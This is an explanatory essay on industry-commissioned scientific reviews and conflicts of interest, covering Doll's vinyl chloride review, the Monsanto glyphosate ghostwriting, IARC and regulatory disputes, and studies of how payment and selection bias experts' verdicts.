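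If vinyl chloride caused these cancers, the most heavily exposed men should generally have had the highest risk. This was true of liver cancer, for which IARC reports that European workers in the highest of five exposure groups had 28 times the risk of those in the lowest. Brain cancer showed no such pattern. Compared with the lowest group, the risk was 1.6 times as high in the highest group but only 0.75 times as high in the second highest, and all the differences could have been due to chance. The North American results by length of exposure were just as irregular.

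The Louisville plant gives another reason to doubt that vinyl chloride caused the brain cancers. It accounted for 15 of the 36 North American brain cancer deaths, with an SMR of 2.29, while the other plants together had an unremarkable 1.12. Louisville also made synthetic rubber, and the men who died of brain cancer there were slightly less likely than their colleagues to have worked in the PVC buildings. Something at Louisville may have raised the risk of brain cancer, but the evidence does not suggest that it was vinyl chloride. By contrast, angiosarcoma at the same plant was strongly associated with vinyl chloride.

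Doll's critics cited an SMR of 1.77, based on 22 deaths, as the brain cancer result for the men who had worked longest. IARC attributes the same figures to men at the oldest plants, and lists only nine deaths among men with 20 or more years of exposure. The mistake matters because a risk that rises with years of exposure would be much stronger evidence that vinyl chloride causes brain cancer than an excess at the oldest plants.

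There is some reason to suspect that the North American study undercounted brain cancers. It excluded men with less than a year of exposure and relied largely on death certificates, which can be wrong. At Louisville, 10 of 28 angiosarcomas were recorded under another cause of death. Missing brain cancers would make the SMR too low. But they could hide a pattern like the liver's only if they were concentrated among the most heavily exposed men and the European study had a similar gap.

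### IARC's revised verdict

IARC reassessed vinyl chloride in volume 97 of its Monographs, in the late 2000s. The working group concluded that the gas causes both angiosarcoma of the liver and hepatocellular carcinoma. It did not find strong evidence that the gas causes cancer of the brain or of the lymphatic and blood-forming tissues, two of the sites that earlier groups had named.

| Cancer | IARC, 1979 and 1987 | Doll, 1988 | North American SMR, 2000 | European SMR, 2001 | IARC, volume 97 |
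|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver: angiosarcoma | Yes | Yes | 3.59 (liver and bile ducts) | 2.40 (all liver cancer) | Yes |
| Liver: hepatocellular carcinoma | Yes (1987) | No | Included above | Included above | Yes |
| Brain | Yes | Probably not | 1.42 | 0.93 | No strong evidence |
| Lung | Yes | Possibly, a small risk | 0.82 | 0.95 | No overall excess |
| Lymphatic and blood-forming tissues | Yes | Probably not | 0.86 | 0.94 | No strong evidence |

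The lung result has one exception, among workers who packed and bagged PVC. Deaths from lung cancer rose with exposure among European workers who had only ever done this job, and a smaller Italian study found more lung cancer among baggers. PVC dust is a more likely cause than vinyl chloride gas, since men who breathed more of the gas in other jobs had no such excess.

The evidence for hepatocellular carcinoma is more limited than for angiosarcoma. The European study identified only ten cases, but the risk was highest among the most heavily exposed men. Exposure was also associated with deaths from cirrhosis, which often precedes this cancer. Much of this evidence appeared after Doll's 1988 review, so his failure to recognise the risk is easier to excuse.

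### Was Doll right about the brain?

Doll was probably right about brain cancer. The later studies cannot rule out a small risk, but they give little reason to think that vinyl chloride causes it. Two IARC working groups had linked vinyl chloride to brain cancer with more confidence than the evidence justified, and a third, which had far more deaths to examine, withdrew the claim. Doll's judgment on cancers of the lymphatic and blood-forming tissues has also held up better so far than that of the early panels, but the 1987 panel did better on hepatocellular carcinoma.

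This does not show whether the association's money influenced Doll. A biased reviewer will still be right whenever the truth suits the client, so one correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgement. His errors are slightly more informative. His mistake about hepatocellular carcinoma favoured the industry, but his suspicion about lung cancer went against it, and later cohorts did not support that suspicion. A reviewer who was simply delivering what his client wanted would probably not have suggested a second cancer.

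Being right does not excuse the silence about who had asked for the review. Readers in 1988 could not consult studies that appeared in 2000 and 2001. They had to decide how far to trust Doll's judgement on a borderline excess of brain cancer, in a review whose largest dataset came from an unpublished industry study. If they had known who asked for the review, they might have checked his calculation, noticed how close the result was to statistical significance, and asked to see the American data, which Doll believed were available on request. Without that information, they had to rely mainly on his reputation, which was what made him valuable to the association.

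## Glyphosate: commissioned reviews, an IARC panel and the regulators

Glyphosate is the weedkiller in Roundup, which Monsanto launched in 1974. US farms used about 280 million pounds of it a year between 2012 and 2018, according to the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS). Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and took on its lawsuits, most of them from people who blame Roundup for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of roughly 60 cancers of the white blood cells.

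Many others assessed glyphosate besides IARC's panel and Wayne Temple, the reviewer New Zealand commissioned. Monsanto had arranged reviews since the 1990s, and it later paid for a panel to respond to IARC's. Regulators in Europe and the United States did their own assessments, which relied heavily on studies that manufacturers supplied. Later research has narrowed the argument over glyphosate but not settled it, whereas it settled most of the argument over vinyl chloride.

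### James Parry's unpublished review

In 1999 Monsanto asked James Parry, a geneticist at the University of Wales in Swansea, to review the evidence on whether glyphosate is genotoxic. Genotoxic substances damage DNA, which can lead to cancer. Parry read a handful of published papers and concluded that glyphosate could damage DNA, probably by causing oxidative stress in cells. Monsanto then sent him more studies, including its own, and he recommended further tests.

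Monsanto did not publish Parry's work, which became public in 2017 after lawyers for people with lymphoma obtained the company's files. In a September 1999 email, the Monsanto toxicologist William Heydens wrote that the company wanted an expert who was comfortable with the genotoxicity evidence and could influence regulators. He did not think Parry was that person yet, and he wrote that Monsanto would not do the studies Parry suggested. Monsanto later said that it had done some of the tests and that further data had eased Parry's concerns.

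Doll had agreed to review vinyl chloride only if he could publish whatever he found. Parry either had no such agreement or did not use it. His concern may have been mistaken, since most regulators later decided that glyphosate does not damage DNA in any way that matters for people, though IARC's panel disagreed. But anyone who searched the journals in 2000 would have found the next, favourable review that Monsanto helped to produce, and not Parry's.

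### The review that Monsanto employees helped to write

In *Safety evaluation and risk assessment of the herbicide Roundup* (2000), Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Williams was a pathologist at New York Medical College, Kroes a toxicologist at Utrecht, and Munro a toxicologist at Cantox, a Canadian consultancy. The article became one of the most cited on glyphosate.

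Internal emails suggest that Monsanto's staff did much of the work on the article. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* quotes a message from May 2000 in which a company official thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors. She expected the article to become the standard reference, and Monsanto planned to use it to defend Roundup and distinguish it from generic competitors. In 2015 Heydens proposed that Monsanto save money on another paper by writing it and having outside scientists "edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled Williams, Kroes and Munro this way.

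The emails do not show how much of the 2000 article Monsanto's employees wrote. Its acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions and support, which Bayer considers adequate disclosure. New York Medical College said in 2017 that it had investigated and found no evidence that Williams broke its rule against signing ghostwritten work. Even so, two sets of emails, written fifteen years apart by people with no reason to invent the story, are strong evidence that employees wrote at least part of the article.

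The journal took eight years to act on the emails. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), nobody complained to the co-editor, Martin van den Berg, until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov of Victoria University of Wellington and the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes asked him to retract the article. He investigated for a month and published the retraction that November. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to him.

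Van den Berg's notice gives several grounds, which Nestle (2026) and ScienceAlert quote:

- Monsanto employees appeared to have written parts of the article without credit as authors, and readers could not tell which parts.
- The conclusions about cancer and genotoxicity relied solely on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other long-term studies existed by then.
- The authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto.

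He did not claim that glyphosate causes cancer, or that the article had misreported the studies it covered.

### The campaign to reverse the retraction

In July 2026 a group of 66 people, mostly toxicologists, demanded that the journal reinstate the article. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called the retraction censorship. They argued that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that the article had said so. They also pointed out that later reviewers who had those studies reached the same conclusion as the article.

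That is a fair answer to the complaint about missing studies, but not to the one about authorship, because an article can be correct and still mislead readers about who wrote it. Two of the later reviews the group cites also had help from Monsanto. *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate* (Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues, 2015) covers fourteen rodent studies and openly lists a Monsanto employee as a co-author. The other review is the work of a panel that Monsanto paid for. The regulators' assessments support the group's case better.

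Ten of the 66 signatories declared ties from the past five years to organisations with an interest in glyphosate. Christopher Borgert, who led the campaign, reported taking part in regulatory or legal proceedings for such an organisation or individual. The other 56 declared nothing. They include Helmut Greim, whose 2015 paper the editorial uses as evidence, and the past and present editors-in-chief of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, which published Greim's paper and the panel's. Five signatories gave the consultancy Exponent as their present or former employer, and two came from Dow Chemical. The group disclosed that AI had assembled the editorial's first rough draft from the authors' summaries.

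Those seeking retractions have interests too. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry. Jason MacLean, who has joined Kaurov and Oreskes in seeking further retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

Van den Berg has refused to reverse his decision. Taylor & Francis, the publisher of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, is investigating Greim's paper and a 2013 review of genotoxicity by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland and one of Greim's co-authors stand by their papers. Bayer calls the allegations absurd.

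The retracted article probably influenced large regulators less than its fame suggests. The US EPA says it uses review articles to find studies it may have missed, then judges those studies itself. Smaller assessments may have relied on the article more. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, noted that Temple had cited it in his review for New Zealand. Shaw took this as proof that the article influenced Temple's conclusion, but a citation alone cannot show that.

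### The IARC working group

IARC's panel of 17 scientists from 11 countries met in Lyon in March 2015 and assessed glyphosate and four insecticides. Aaron Blair, a retired epidemiologist from the US National Cancer Institute, chaired the panel. The panel followed IARC's usual rules on membership, conflicts of interest and public evidence.

The panel judged the human evidence "limited". Several case-control studies, which compare past exposures in people with and without a disease, had found more glyphosate use among people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The panel pooled the available studies and estimated a relative risk of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65), meaning that users had 30% more lymphoma than non-users. Case-control studies depend on memory, and people with cancer may try harder to recall past exposures. A large American cohort study, which asked farmers about their pesticide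 use before they fell ill, had shown no clear excess by 2005.

The panel graded the animal evidence "sufficient", partly because of kidney tumours in a mouse study that Monsanto had commissioned. Male mice in four groups of about 50 received no glyphosate, a low dose, a middle dose or a very high dose. By the count the panel used, 1, 0, 1 and 3 of them developed kidney tumours. Comparing only the high-dose and untreated groups gives weak evidence, because chance would put at least three of their four tumours in the high-dose group about a third of the time. A trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. On these figures, chance would produce a trend this strong only about 3% of the time.

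The panel relied on trend tests, while European assessors had first relied mainly on comparing each dose with the untreated group. Trend tests make better use of the data when tumours are rare. But researchers examine dozens of tissues in a rodent experiment, so a few trends will look significant by chance, and the dose here was very high. The original pathologist did not record the tumour in the untreated group. An expert whom Monsanto hired reported it after re-examining the slides in 1985, and adding it weakened the trend.

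The panel also found strong evidence that glyphosate damages DNA and causes oxidative stress, the two effects that had worried Parry. It placed glyphosate in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on limited evidence of cancer in humans and sufficient evidence in animals. Retraction Watch's 2025 article and Shaw's comments both wrongly describe the classification as "possibly carcinogenic", the label for Group 2B.

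### The disputes over Portier and the unpublished cohort data

Christopher Portier, a statistician who had held senior posts at US health agencies, attended the meeting as an invited specialist. He had chaired the advisory group that recommended glyphosate for evaluation, and he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. IARC treated that job as a conflict of interest, so he had no part in the verdict.

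Later that month Portier signed a consulting agreement with a law firm and soon began advising lawyers suing Monsanto over glyphosate. He testified in 2017 that he had earned about $160,000 from the work. In November 2015 he led some 90 scientists in a letter urging the European Commission to disregard its own food safety agency's verdict on glyphosate. Critics said he should have told the Commission about his legal work. He did declare it when a journal published a version of the letter in 2016.

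The criticism of that letter is reasonable. It is harder to show that Portier's later earnings affected the panel, since 17 other people decided the verdict and he did the glyphosate work afterwards. IARC's rule dealt with the interest he had declared, but a declaration cannot cover work that a member or adviser accepts after the meeting, even though the prospect of such work could influence them beforehand.

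The second dispute concerns the Agricultural Health Study, an American cohort of farmers and other pesticide users. By 2013 its researchers had drafted an update that showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Blair was one of those researchers and knew the result when he chaired the panel, but the panel could not use the update because no journal had published it. Reuters reported in 2017 that Blair had testified that the data would have lowered the panel's estimate of risk and made glyphosate less likely to meet IARC's criteria.

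Here IARC's rule against unpublished evidence kept out government-funded research that had no obvious bias towards industry. If the panel had seen the data and downgraded the human evidence to "inadequate", it might have settled on 2B. It could also have kept 2A by relying more heavily on the mechanistic evidence, and nobody can know which it would have chosen.

Reuters also compared a draft of the panel's chapter on animal studies with the final version and found ten places where the panel had removed or replaced a statement that glyphosate did not cause tumours. IARC answered that most of the changes concerned Greim's review, and that the review did not give enough detail for the panel to check its conclusions. This is plausible, but outsiders have no good way to test it because IARC does not release drafts or minutes.

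### The panel that Monsanto paid for

After IARC's announcement, Monsanto hired the consultancy Intertek, which had earlier bought Munro's firm Cantox, to assemble a panel. Sixteen scientists signed the main report in 2016. They divided into four groups, much as IARC's members do, to cover exposure, human cancer studies, animal studies and genotoxicity. They concluded that the evidence did not support IARC's verdict and that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people. The journal's foreword was titled *Evaluating the potential carcinogenic hazard of glyphosate* (2016), so the panel was answering IARC's question about hazard rather than a separate one about risk.

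The members were experts, but Monsanto already knew several of them well. They included Williams, Greim, Kier and Kirkland, as well as John Acquavella, a former Monsanto epidemiologist whom the company paid directly.

The papers disclosed that Monsanto had funded the project through Intertek, and stated that no Monsanto employee or lawyer had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. But emails from the lawsuits showed that Heydens had read drafts and proposed edits. In September 2018 the journal published an expression of concern, and the authors then issued long corrections about their ties to Monsanto and the company's involvement. The journal left the papers' scientific conclusions in place.

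This panel had broad expertise, separate subgroups and a published report, but Monsanto paid for its members, had worked with several of them before and commented on their text. If the original disclosure had been true, the panel would have deserved more trust than Monsanto's own scientists. Heydens's edits removed much of that advantage, and readers learned of the edits only because people sued the company.

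### Regulators and confidential studies

EPA published its main cancer evaluation in its *Glyphosate Issue Paper* (2016) and concluded in 2017 that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached a similar conclusion in 2015. The European Chemicals Agency, which classifies chemicals for the EU, decided in 2017 and again in 2022 that glyphosate does not qualify as a carcinogen. It reaffirmed this decision in November 2026 after considering new research, according to FarmingUK's *Farmers handed glyphosate reprieve as future use hangs in balance* (2026).

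The regulators saw evidence that IARC's panel did not. A company that wants to sell a pesticide has to pay for safety tests and give regulators the results. The reports often run to hundreds of pages and list the findings for every animal, far more detail than in a journal article. For decades regulators treated most of these reports as confidential. Regulators therefore have better data than most academics, but the company chooses the laboratory, and outsiders cannot check how regulators interpret the results.

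In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had wrongly withheld parts of glyphosate studies from members of the European Parliament and a researcher. Since 2021, EU law has required EFSA to publish the studies companies submit, with limited exceptions. A future IARC panel should therefore have less reason to complain that it cannot see company data.

A separate controversy concerned Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), which drafted the EU's health assessment. In January 2019 the plagiarism researcher Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at an Austrian environmental group, published an analysis for members of the European Parliament. They found that about half the text in BfR's chapters on published health studies came from the manufacturers' application, including a passage on how the companies had judged those studies. BfR replied that assessors routinely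 adopt an applicant's text if they have checked it and agree with it.

Copying by BfR would be harmless for a description of an experiment, but a judgement about whether an independent study is reliable determines how much that study counts. Readers took the judgements in those chapters to be BfR's own. Because the text was copied, outsiders cannot tell whether BfR checked it.

EPA's process also had problems. In December 2016 it consulted an outside scientific panel, whose members disagreed over whether the agency had followed its own guidelines for assessing cancer. Before the meeting, EPA had removed an epidemiologist, Peter Infante, from the panel after a trade group for pesticide makers objected to him. EPA (2022) recounts that environmental and farmworker groups later challenged its interim decision in court. In June 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the human health part of that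 decision, holding that its cancer finding was not adequately supported. EPA withdrew the whole decision that September, but maintains that the withdrawal does not mean the finding was wrong.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Assessment | Who arranged it | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry, 1999 | Monsanto | Published papers, then company studies | May damage DNA, more tests needed |
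| Williams and colleagues, 2000 | Monsanto employees helped to write it | For cancer, Monsanto's unpublished studies | No health risk |
| IARC, 2015 | IARC | Published and public studies | Probably carcinogenic |
| Intertek panel, 2016 | Monsanto | Published and company studies | Unlikely to cause cancer |
| EPA, 2017 | US government | Published and company studies | Not likely to be carcinogenic |
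| European Chemicals Agency, 2017, 2022 and 2026 | EU | Published and company studies | No cancer classification |

On its web page *Glyphosate*, updated in August 2026, EPA attributes its disagreement with IARC mainly to the difference between hazard and risk. That difference explains part of the disagreement, since an agency that sets limits for food can reasonably discount tumours in mice that ate huge doses. But the European Chemicals Agency, like IARC, classifies chemicals by hazard, and it has rejected IARC's conclusion three times.

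Differences in the evidence explain more. In a 2019 article, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist, compared the genotoxicity tests that EPA and IARC had used. EPA relied mostly on unpublished company tests, 99% of which were negative, and IARC relied mostly on published tests, 70% of which were positive. EPA also concentrated on pure glyphosate, while IARC gave heavy weight to tests of weedkillers as sold, which contain other ingredients that may be more toxic than glyphosate. Benbrook has testified for people suing Monsanto, so his interpretation deserves some caution, but readers can check his counts against the two agencies' tables.

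His figures may arise because companies choose test designs that tend to find nothing, or because they follow standard protocols that give fewer false positives than academic experiments do. Journals also prefer positive results, which would bias the published evidence toward finding an effect. All three probably contribute.

IARC, EPA and the European agencies all considered the kidney tumours in mice, but they disagreed over which statistical test to trust and how much weight to give results at a very high dose. Experts with no financial stake can disagree on both questions.

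Commercial interests are most visible in how Monsanto dealt with its own reviewers. It left Parry's warning unpublished, helped to write the article by Williams and colleagues, and edited a panel report that claimed to be free of such editing. This distorted what the public could read about glyphosate, but it cannot easily explain the verdicts of the large regulators, which examined the original studies and mostly agreed with one another. However, the regulators relied on many of the same company tests, so their errors would be correlated, since a flaw in those tests would mislead all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests.

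### The human evidence since 2015

Gabriella Andreotti and colleagues published the Agricultural Health Study update in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in May 2018. They followed 54,251 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, 83% of whom had used glyphosate. Compared with people who had never used it, the heaviest users had a relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of 0.87 (confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). Their relative risk of acute myeloid leukaemia, a rarer cancer, was 2.44 (0.94 to 6.32), but the interval is wide enough that the excess could be due to chance.

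This is the strongest single study because participants reported their pesticide use before they became ill. Its main weakness is that more than a third of them did not answer a second questionnaire. The researchers had to estimate these participants' later use statistically, and errors in such estimates often hide a small risk.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the new cohort result with five case-control studies in *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma*. They used the most heavily exposed group in each study where they could, reasoning that a real effect would be clearest there. They found a relative risk of 1.41 (interval 1.13 to 1.75). About 2 in 100 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma during their lives, and heavy use would raise that to nearly 3 in 100 if the estimate reflected cause and effect.

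Zhang and colleagues used the Agricultural Health Study result that ignored the most recent 20 years of exposure, on the grounds that lymphoma takes a long time to develop. The choice is defensible, but it moved the largest study's relative risk from slightly below 1 (0.87) to slightly above it (1.12). Three of the five authors had served on EPA's 2016 advisory panel.

Monsanto had paid two Exponent epidemiologists, Ellen Chang and Elizabeth Delzell, for a similar analysis. Their draft, which became public as *Heydens Comments on Chang and Delzell Draft* (2019), gave a relative risk of 1.3 with an interval of 1.0 to 1.6, almost exactly what IARC's panel had calculated. Chang and Delzell did not think the association established cause and effect. Monsanto's funding did not lead to a different estimate, and the dispute is over whether bias in the case-control studies explains the excess risk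 that both sides found.

Newer animal evidence is also in dispute. Panzacchi and colleagues (2025), in *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate*, reported increases in tumours in a large rat experiment by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy. The epidemiology blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, considers the increases inconsistent and mostly confined to extremely high doses. EPA has said it will evaluate the study.

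### The US reassessment

EPA is now redoing its cancer evaluation, under pressure from other parts of the government to scrutinize glyphosate more closely. In late 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services asked NIEHS to review the evidence on glyphosate and cancer. The department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is a longtime critic of glyphosate and belonged to the legal team that won a verdict against Monsanto in 2018. The sponsor of this commissioned review therefore had an interest in finding harm, the opposite of Monsanto's interest.

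NIEHS originally planned to grade the strength of the evidence, but its *Protocol Development* explains that it dropped that step to refocus the work for journal publication. In November 2026, NIEHS released two reviews and a summary that had not yet gone through peer review. They concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were generally small and that studies had not reproduced them consistently.

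Commentators read the documents in opposite ways. Health Nerd pointed out that the two human studies NIEHS rated highest found no association, and that NIEHS could not rule out chance. Balter, in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*, emphasised that the human and animal evidence pointed towards a cancer risk and that none of the reviews found glyphosate safe. The findings on human studies come close to what IARC calls "limited" evidence. If NIEHS had kept its grades, readers could have compared its verdict directly with IARC's.

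EPA and the health department agreed in September 2026 to share research on glyphosate. EPA kept sole authority over the decision, according to National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). In August, EPA expected to finish its health assessment by the end of 2026, but in September *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) reported that it would come early in 2027. The EU's food safety agency expects to report on the newest research by July 2027.

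EPA's judgment on glyphosate now carries unusual legal weight. In the summer of 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that Bayer is not liable for failing to warn of risks while EPA has repeatedly maintained that glyphosate is safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link*. A judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement of most current and future Roundup claims in November, at about the time the NIEHS reviews appeared. If EPA changed its position, the question of warnings could reopen, but one legal analyst told the newspaper that the settlement would still give Bayer important protection.

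## How payment changes verdicts: surveys and experiments

Monsanto left James Parry's unwelcome review of glyphosate unpublished, yet two epidemiologists it paid calculated almost the same cancer risk as IARC's panel. Single cases like these can't show how much payment usually changes a verdict. Some researchers have compared the verdicts of many reviews by authors with and without financial ties. Others have run experiments that randomly assigned who paid, which is a much better test of whether payment caused the difference.

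### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, on the health effects of breathing other people's tobacco smoke. They counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the author was known to have taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing.

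| Authors | Found passive smoking not harmful | Found it harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Not affiliated | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 39 | 67 | 106 |

The usual summary of such a table is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of cases that went one way divided by the number that went the other. For affiliated authors, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For other authors, they were 10 to 65, or about 0.154. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94. Barnes and Bero then used a regression to adjust for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5.

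Affiliated authors found passive smoking harmless 94% of the time, compared with 13% for unaffiliated authors, so they were about seven times as likely to do so. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, misinterpreted the figure of 88 as meaning that they were 88 times as likely. Bero made a similar mistake in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, when she wrote that reviews finding no harm were about 90 times more likely to have industry funding than reviews finding harm. In the table, 74% of the reviews that found no harm had affiliated authors, compared with 3% of those that found harm, so the correct figure is about 25.

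The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews found harm. If two more had, the unadjusted odds ratio would have dropped from 94 to 44. The association would still be very strong, but the exact number means little.

In the regression, measured quality explained almost none of the gap between sponsor-affiliated and other authors, which does not support the idea that readers could discard a sponsor's reviews on quality alone. Whether quality mattered at all is less clear, because the interval for its odds ratio ran from below 0.1 to 67.5. Bero reads this as no association, but there are too few data to rule out a large one in either direction.

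Later evidence went against the affiliated authors. In 1986 the US Surgeon General, an IARC panel and the National Research Council (a US scientific advisory body) each concluded that passive smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Research since then has repeatedly confirmed this, according to the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (2006). The early reviews deserve some leniency, since the Surgeon General's own 1982 report had found the evidence insufficient to conclude that passive smoking causes lung cancer. But year of publication did not explain the pattern either.

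Most readers could not see the pattern because, according to the BMJ item, three quarters of the articles did not say who had funded them.

### Recommendations on drugs and medical devices

Tobacco may be an extreme case, because its makers had so much to lose and the evidence against them was so strong. In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) studied medicine and left tobacco out. They combined earlier studies of documents by authors with and without financial ties to drug or device companies, and compared how often each group recommended the product.

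The difference was expressed as a relative risk. If half of the unconflicted documents favoured the product, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63% of the conflicted ones did.

| Type of document | Documents in the estimate | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
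| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |

Narrative reviews are surveys of the literature without a systematic search. All four estimates point towards more favourable verdicts from people with conflicts, but each interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. Combining the four types gave an estimate of 1.26 (interval 1.09 to 1.44). Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that calculation in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than its interval suggests.

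These figures do not support a comparison between panels and single authors. Groups usually write guidelines and committee reports, while one person or a few people usually write opinion pieces and narrative reviews. The estimate for narrative reviews is identical to the one for committees. The estimate for opinion pieces is much higher, but its interval is so wide that a gap this large between them and committee reports would arise by chance about 15% of the time. A difference could also come from the rules rather than the number of authors, because editorials follow no standard method and guidelines increasingly do.

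Another problem is that a committee counted as conflicted even if only one of its many members had a financial tie, whereas an editorial with one author counted only if that author had one. Even if payment affected every individual equally, the committees would therefore show a weaker association, because most of their members might have no tie. The researchers found no difference between documents in which at least half of the authors had conflicts and those in which fewer did, but they had little data for this test. Individual committee members with ties were 14% more likely to vote for approval, a result that depends partly on how US drug advisers are chosen.

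In 15 of the 21 studies, the association could also come from other differences between the conflicted and unconflicted documents, such as the drugs or patients they covered. If companies pay more specialists in fields where new drugs work unusually well, those specialists would write more favourable recommendations even if the money had no effect on them. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023), written by critics of guidelines who want readers to take conflicts seriously, acknowledges that it remains uncertain how much conflicts influence recommendations.

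Interests other than money may matter too. In one study of 12 guidelines on mammography, panels that included a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening (interval for the ratio, 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study does not cleanly separate professional outlook from income.

### Selection and influence

A sponsor can get a favourable verdict without changing anybody's mind, by selecting experts who already agree with it. Suppose 100 experts have considered a chemical and 20 of them honestly doubt that it is dangerous. If the manufacturer hires ten of the doubters, all ten reviews will be favourable. Selection differs from influence, in which the same expert reaches a different verdict because of who is paying.

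Surveys like those on smoking and medicines cannot show whether payment changes reviewers' verdicts or companies select reviewers who already agree with them. Selection is especially plausible in Barnes and Bero's study because they counted people who had taken part in industry-sponsored activities as affiliated, and the industry presumably invited many of them because it liked their views. Bero describes internal documents that show the industry's efforts to recruit scientists. In a 1978 memo, the chief lawyer of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that some research projects were "designed to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". Philip Morris proposed organising teams of scientists in key countries to keep the controversy over passive smoking alive, according to notes of a 1988 meeting of the British industry.

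The same documents contain evidence of influence. Tobacco companies funded a Japanese study intended to discredit an influential finding that smokers' wives had more lung cancer. A law firm managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it. An industry consultant then published the results as sole author, acknowledging only tobacco companies' financial support. One of the Japanese investigators, who had kept the original data, later reported that the consultant had left out data that contradicted the study's conclusion.

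What a regulator should do depends on whether the main problem is that payment sways reviewers or that companies choose reviewers who already agree with them. Paying the same reviewers from a neutral fund should help with the first problem, but it does nothing about the second if the company still picks the reviewer. The bias may be equally large in both cases, and equally harmful to readers, who receive an unrepresentative opinion whether or not the reviewer is sincere.

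### The experiment on forensic experts

In many American cases, the prosecution and the defence each hire their own forensic psychologist or psychiatrist to assess an offender for the court. Earlier studies had found that the two sides' experts scored the same people differently, but lawyers might simply have been hiring experts whose views suited them. To rule out this explanation, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, chose at random which side paid each expert.

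The researchers offered experienced experts from several states a free two-day workshop on assessing sexual offenders, and 118 attended. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. They came back weeks later, met a real lawyer and scored case files. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, everyone received the same four files. The published analysis covers 108 experts, some of whom believed they were working for the prosecution and the others for the defence.

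Each expert used two scoring systems. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits, such as lack of remorse, that relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. Static-99R relies mostly on facts, such as the offender's age and past convictions. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores on both than those who thought the defence had hired them. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R.

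The largest effect size in the study was a *d* of 0.85, and the typical one was smaller. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if scoring were impartial.

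According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, prosecution experts' scores on the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40, averaged about three points higher than defence experts' scores in each of the three main cases. In nearly a third of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. A judge who heard one expert from each side would often have heard widely different scores, for reasons that had little to do with the offender.

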